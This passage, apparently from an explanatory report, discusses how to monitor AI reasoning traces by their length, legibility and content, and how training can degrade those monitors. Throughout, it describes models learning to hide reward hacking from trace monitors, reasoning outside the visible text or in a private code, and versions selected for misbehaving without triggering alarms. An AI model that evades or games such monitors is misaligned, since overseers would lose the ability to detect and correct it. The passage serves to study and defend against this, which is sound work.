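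The effect of training pressure probably depends on its strength and target. A grader that can see a trace may rarely base its score on it, while Google's penalty directly targeted hacking. *CoT Monitoring* found that adding a trace monitor to the reward produced more capable and better-behaved agents while the training pressure was low. A developer can't rely on keeping the pressure low enough, because the first sign that it is too high may be cleaner traces.

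### What a monitor of length or legibility needs

A monitor first needs a baseline for each model and each kind of task. In Roytburg and colleagues' data, Gemma-3-12B averaged 686 tokens per trace and OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716, more than eight times as many. An evaluator can put both on one scale with

z = (ln L − average ln L) / s,

where L is the length of the new trace and s is the standard deviation of log length for that model and task. Taking s as 0.6 and the averages above as typical lengths, a trace of 5,000 tokens has a z of 3.3 for Gemma-3-12B, which is extraordinary, and −0.2 for OpenReasoning-32B, which is unremarkable.

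The evaluator needs enough traces in the baseline to set a reliable length limit. If the limit is meant to flag only the longest 1 percent of correct attempts and the baseline has 100 of them, the limit depends on a single trace. With 1,000, about ten traces exceed the limit. Legibility scores also need a baseline, and the evaluator should use the same model or person to score every test, because a text that one reader can't follow may be clear to another.

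There is also a limit to what an evaluator can infer from unusually short traces. Tasks with a known number of steps, such as deciding whether a long string contains more 1s than 0s, can help to interpret them. If a new version of a model stays as accurate on these tasks but its traces stop growing with the size of the input, it is probably doing more of its work outside the text. The evaluator should then give less weight to short traces on other tasks.

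Any change in training can make the baseline obsolete. Suppose the natural logarithm of trace length is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.6 for both right and wrong traces, and wrong traces are typically 1.8 times as long as right ones. A length limit that flags 5 percent of right traces then catches 25 percent of wrong ones. If the developer adds a length penalty that halves every trace, the same limit catches under 4 percent of wrong traces, even though the model makes as many mistakes as before. Someone monitoring the model could easily mistake the sharp drop in alarms for an improvement.

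An evaluator can recalibrate a length or legibility monitor by rerunning a fixed set of problems with known answers after every change to the model's training, data or architecture. Outsiders who can't see a commercial model's trace can do this for a length monitor but not for a legibility monitor. For monitoring behaviour, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of its test sets and the code for g-mean².

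Recalibrating a monitor can't restore a signal that training has taught the model to suppress. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called trace monitoring promising but fragile and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it. The safest policy for a legibility or content monitor is to keep its score out of the reward, as Google also concluded from its accident. Length is harder to keep out of the reward because developers have good reasons to penalise it, including cost. Developers who penalise length can still measure it, but should expect its relation to error to change.

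Training for informative traces may be possible without training against a monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage that rewards traces for their mutual information with the model's own output:

I = H(output) − H(output | trace)

The first term is the uncertainty about the output before reading the trace, and the second is the uncertainty after. If an output is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the trace lets an observer predict which with 90 percent confidence, 0.47 bits remain, so the trace supplies 0.53 bits.

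Monitorability improved in all three models trained with a reward for traces that carry information about the output. Before this training, one model's traces had become less monitorable through compression, another's through training against a monitor and the third's through training on artificial documents. A trace in a private code could in principle also carry information about the output, so the reward doesn't guarantee that people can read the result.

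Even with such training, a developer must not use the monitor's score to choose between versions of a model. Picking the version with the fewest alarms is a mild form of training against the monitor, and it favours versions that misbehave without triggering alarms as well as those that behave well.
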